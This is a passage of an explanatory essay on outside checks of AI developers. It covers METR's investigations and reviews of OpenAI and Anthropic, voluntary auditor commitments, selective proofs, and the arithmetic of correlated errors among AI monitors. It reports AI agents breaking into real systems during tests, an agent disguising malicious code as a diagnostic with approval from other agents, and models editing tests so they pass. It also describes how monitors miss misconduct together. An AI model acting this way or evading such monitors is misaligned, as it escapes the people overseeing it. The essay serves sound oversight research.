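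Critics objected that no other industry would call this independent. They argued that METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill, and that OpenAI got credit for an outside investigation without accepting the scrutiny that should come with it. Some wanted investigators to have powers like those of US air accident investigators, imposed by law if companies won't agree to them.

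In their report, Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement by pointing to their broad access and to OpenAI's two invitations to return and fill gaps they had found. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation. They also disclose that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

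That disclosure supports part of the critics' case, since a checker that takes no fee, like METR, can still have access to lose. But it also makes it less likely that the investigators were hiding serious pressure. The limits on scope seem more damaging than the redactions, because the investigators could warn readers about a redaction that mattered, whereas they couldn't know what the excluded questions would have revealed.

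Shortly before the agreement, METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access METR asked for. The July investigation provided only some of that access.

| Access that METR says investigators need | What they had in the July investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
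| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most of which arrived after they had shown that the first set was incomplete |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ideally, retraining the model without parts of its data to see what caused the behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

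METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. Outsiders learned a good deal from the six-day July investigation about what the agents did, but almost nothing about why training produced agents that would do it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the risks from its own models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to the report's contents list, this rating is based on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing,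 and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if a model did misbehave.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

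This endorsement is much narrower than "METR agrees that the risk is low" suggests. An argument from limited capability gets weaker as models become more capable, and the reviewers didn't find the other arguments strong enough to replace it.

The review was partly independent. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the conclusion followed from the evidence but had no separate way to check whether the evidence was accurate or complete. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

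A critical review that a company could have vetoed is fairly convincing, because the reviewers had a reason to soften it. Readers should be somewhat more careful with favourable conclusions from such a checker, including that the risk was low. They also can't tell from published reviews whether a company has ever vetoed one.

METR's access has varied a good deal. For METR's March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided the unredacted report and other materials. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. METR's October review came out five days later, but METR did it without that access because it had agreed to the review under the earlier terms.

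METR had wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

Readers could check less of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.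 Outsiders know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

Preparing for an outside review can turn up evidence before the review begins. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company noticed the omission only in August, while assembling material for METR. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had hidden the incident.

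SE Gyges doubts that any of this amounts to real oversight, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would generally count as too conflicted to audit it.

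The point about authority is the hardest to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily and can end the arrangement. Social ties are hard to avoid, because many of the people who can evaluate leading models know the people who build them. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, but METR still depends on it for access.

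### The auditors that six companies have agreed to hire

Other developers have now promised something similar. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. Each also agreed to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. They are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

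If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that produced false reports in Gujarat. It may work better, because the auditors will have reputations to protect and the public is watching AI more closely than it watched factory emissions in Gujarat. But Parmalat's and Wirecard's auditors also had reputations to protect, and they still approved false accounts. An auditor who only checked compliance with standards the company had written would also have little independence of scope.

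The companies could copy Gujarat more closely by paying into a common fund. An outside body would assign auditors at random and pay them from the fund, and a second team would repeat a random part of each audit. But random assignment is harder with six AI companies than with hundreds of factories. Few organisations can do this work, a new team needs time to learn a company's systems, and a company may not want an auditor who has just come from a competitor. A fixed term of several years, which the company couldn't cut short, would avoid much of the disruption of changing auditors. It would also remove the threat of dismissal, as long as the company had no say in reappointing the auditor.

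The auditors will also need someone to act on what they find. Plants in Gujarat faced a regulator that could punish them, but under a voluntary commitment a company could receive a bad audit and change nothing. Publishing the findings would help, since customers, insurers and legislators could then respond. The auditors' right to publish may therefore matter as much as who pays them.

### Proof of what is easy to prove

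A company that controls the scope of a check can also mislead outsiders with true claims, by proving only what is easy to prove. For instance, a provider could use the recomputation methods to prove that customers are getting the model they paid for. That would be useful to the programmer in the invoice example, but she still wouldn't know whether the model edits tests to make them pass.

In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) raise a related objection to cryptographic and statistical methods for verifying claims about AI systems. The designers of these methods have to simplify a governance problem before a computer can check it. Paris and colleagues argue that the simplifications rest on unexamined assumptions, which leave loopholes for dishonest developers and lead people to trust the process too much.

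The economists Grossman and Milgrom gave a partial answer in separate 1981 papers, which showed that a sceptical listener can sometimes get everyone to disclose. Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company can prove its score at no cost. If all of them stayed silent, outsiders would assume an average of 50, so every company above 50 would gain by proving its score. Outsiders would then assume an average of 25 for the companies still silent, and those above 25 would speak up. This continues until only the very worst have any reason to stay silent.

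The argument depends on outsiders knowing what a company could have proved. If no developer can prove that its model has no hidden aims, outsiders learn nothing from a company's silence about them. A company with a badly aligned model can then stay silent like other developers while publishing a long list of proofs about other things.

Trager also warns that when developers learn to make systems safer at a given level of performance, competition may lead them to give up part of the safety gain for more performance. Verification could prevent this if each developer could confirm that the others were holding back too. But if they can verify only one kind of safeguard, they may maintain that one and cut back on the others, much as misconduct in Olken's villages moved into hiring.

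A limited proof still has some value because it rules out one kind of deception. But the outsider should choose which claims the company is asked to prove, as an auditor chooses which accounts to confirm. If the company declines to prove something its competitors have proved, she should count that against it. If nobody can prove a claim, she should record it as unproven, however many other claims the company has proved.

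### When two checkers make the same mistake

Even a checker with its own evidence, its own funding and full control over what it checks may be wrong in the same cases as everyone else. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of bad runs. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of bad runs (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If they always miss the same runs, the second monitor adds nothing and 20% get past both.

If two monitors each miss 20% of the time and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12% of the time, halfway between 4% for independent monitors and 20% for monitors that always agree. It is as if the second monitor repeated the first one's verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 12%. In general, two monitors with miss rate m and correlation r both miss with probability rm + (1 − r)m².

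We can picture ten monitors with a correlation of 0.5 in the same way, as sharing a single verdict half the time and judging independently the other half.

| Correlation between monitors | Two monitors both miss | Ten monitors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | About 1 in 10 million |
| 0.5 | 12% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

Adding eight more monitors therefore achieves almost nothing when errors are correlated in this way. A worse monitor can be a better addition if it fails for different reasons. If the first monitor misses 20% of bad runs and a second independently misses 60%, the share that both miss also falls to 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%.

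Shared errors can also make an overseer think that she has found nearly everything. Suppose there are 100 bad runs and each of two monitors finds 80. A common estimate of the total multiplies the two counts and divides by the number of runs that both found. If the monitors are independent, both find 64 of the same runs, and 80 × 80 / 64 gives the correct total of 100. If their detections have a correlation of 0.5, both find 72 of the same runs, and the estimate falls to about 89. Together they have found 88, so the overseer concludes that they missed about one bad run when they actually missed 12.

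*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models are wrong together. It compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched about 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

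Goel, Struber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models grew more capable, and that a model acting as a judge tended to give higher scores to models similar to itself.

These figures can't go straight into the formula. The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while the formula requires how often both are wrong on the same case. Some wrong options are also tempting to anyone, including people. And models may make different kinds of errors when looking for misconduct in a transcript than when answering exam questions. Both studies used models that are now old, but neither provides evidence that monitors will become more independent as they improve, and an overseer has no good reason to assume a correlation of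 zero.

In one small example from the July investigation, an analysis agent played down malicious code disguised as a diagnostic, and the investigators then had a second agent review the case. The second agent suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the agent responsible for the code had approval from the other agents on the message board. The second opinion was further from the investigators' own view than the first, so a majority vote between the two would have been misleading.

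Anthropic also uses Claude to check Claude. After finding the fourth incident, the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, since nobody could have read that many transcripts by hand, but finding four known incidents is a small test of what the search would miss. The August risk report also includes a section with Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may catch mistakes in the argument, but it is poor evidence on whether Claude has aims it would prefer not to reveal.

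Claude saw only what the first scan in that search had flagged, so a bad run escaped if either stage missed it, whereas two monitors working side by side would both have to miss it. If each stage independently missed 20% of bad runs, the search as a whole would miss 36%. This is another reason to send the second checker a random sample of the runs that the first one did not flag.

Using a monitor from another company is a sensible start, but the measurements suggest that it won't be enough. A monitor that relies on a different kind of evidence is more promising. A misleading explanation in a transcript might persuade two language models for the same reason, but it has no effect on a simple rule that compares the servers in the gateway's log with a list of permitted ones. The rule misses other things, such as misconduct on a permitted server, but there is little reason to expect a language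 model to miss the same things.

An overseer can also measure directly how much two monitors' errors overlap by giving both the same planted cases. Suppose she plants 200 bad runs and each monitor misses 40. If their errors are independent, both should miss the same run about 8 times. If that happens 24 times, the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and she should expect both to miss about 12% of misconduct like the cases she planted. Checking how often the monitors agree on ordinary runs won't reveal this, because they can agree and both be wrong, just as MI5's double agents sent Germany false reports that agreed with one another.
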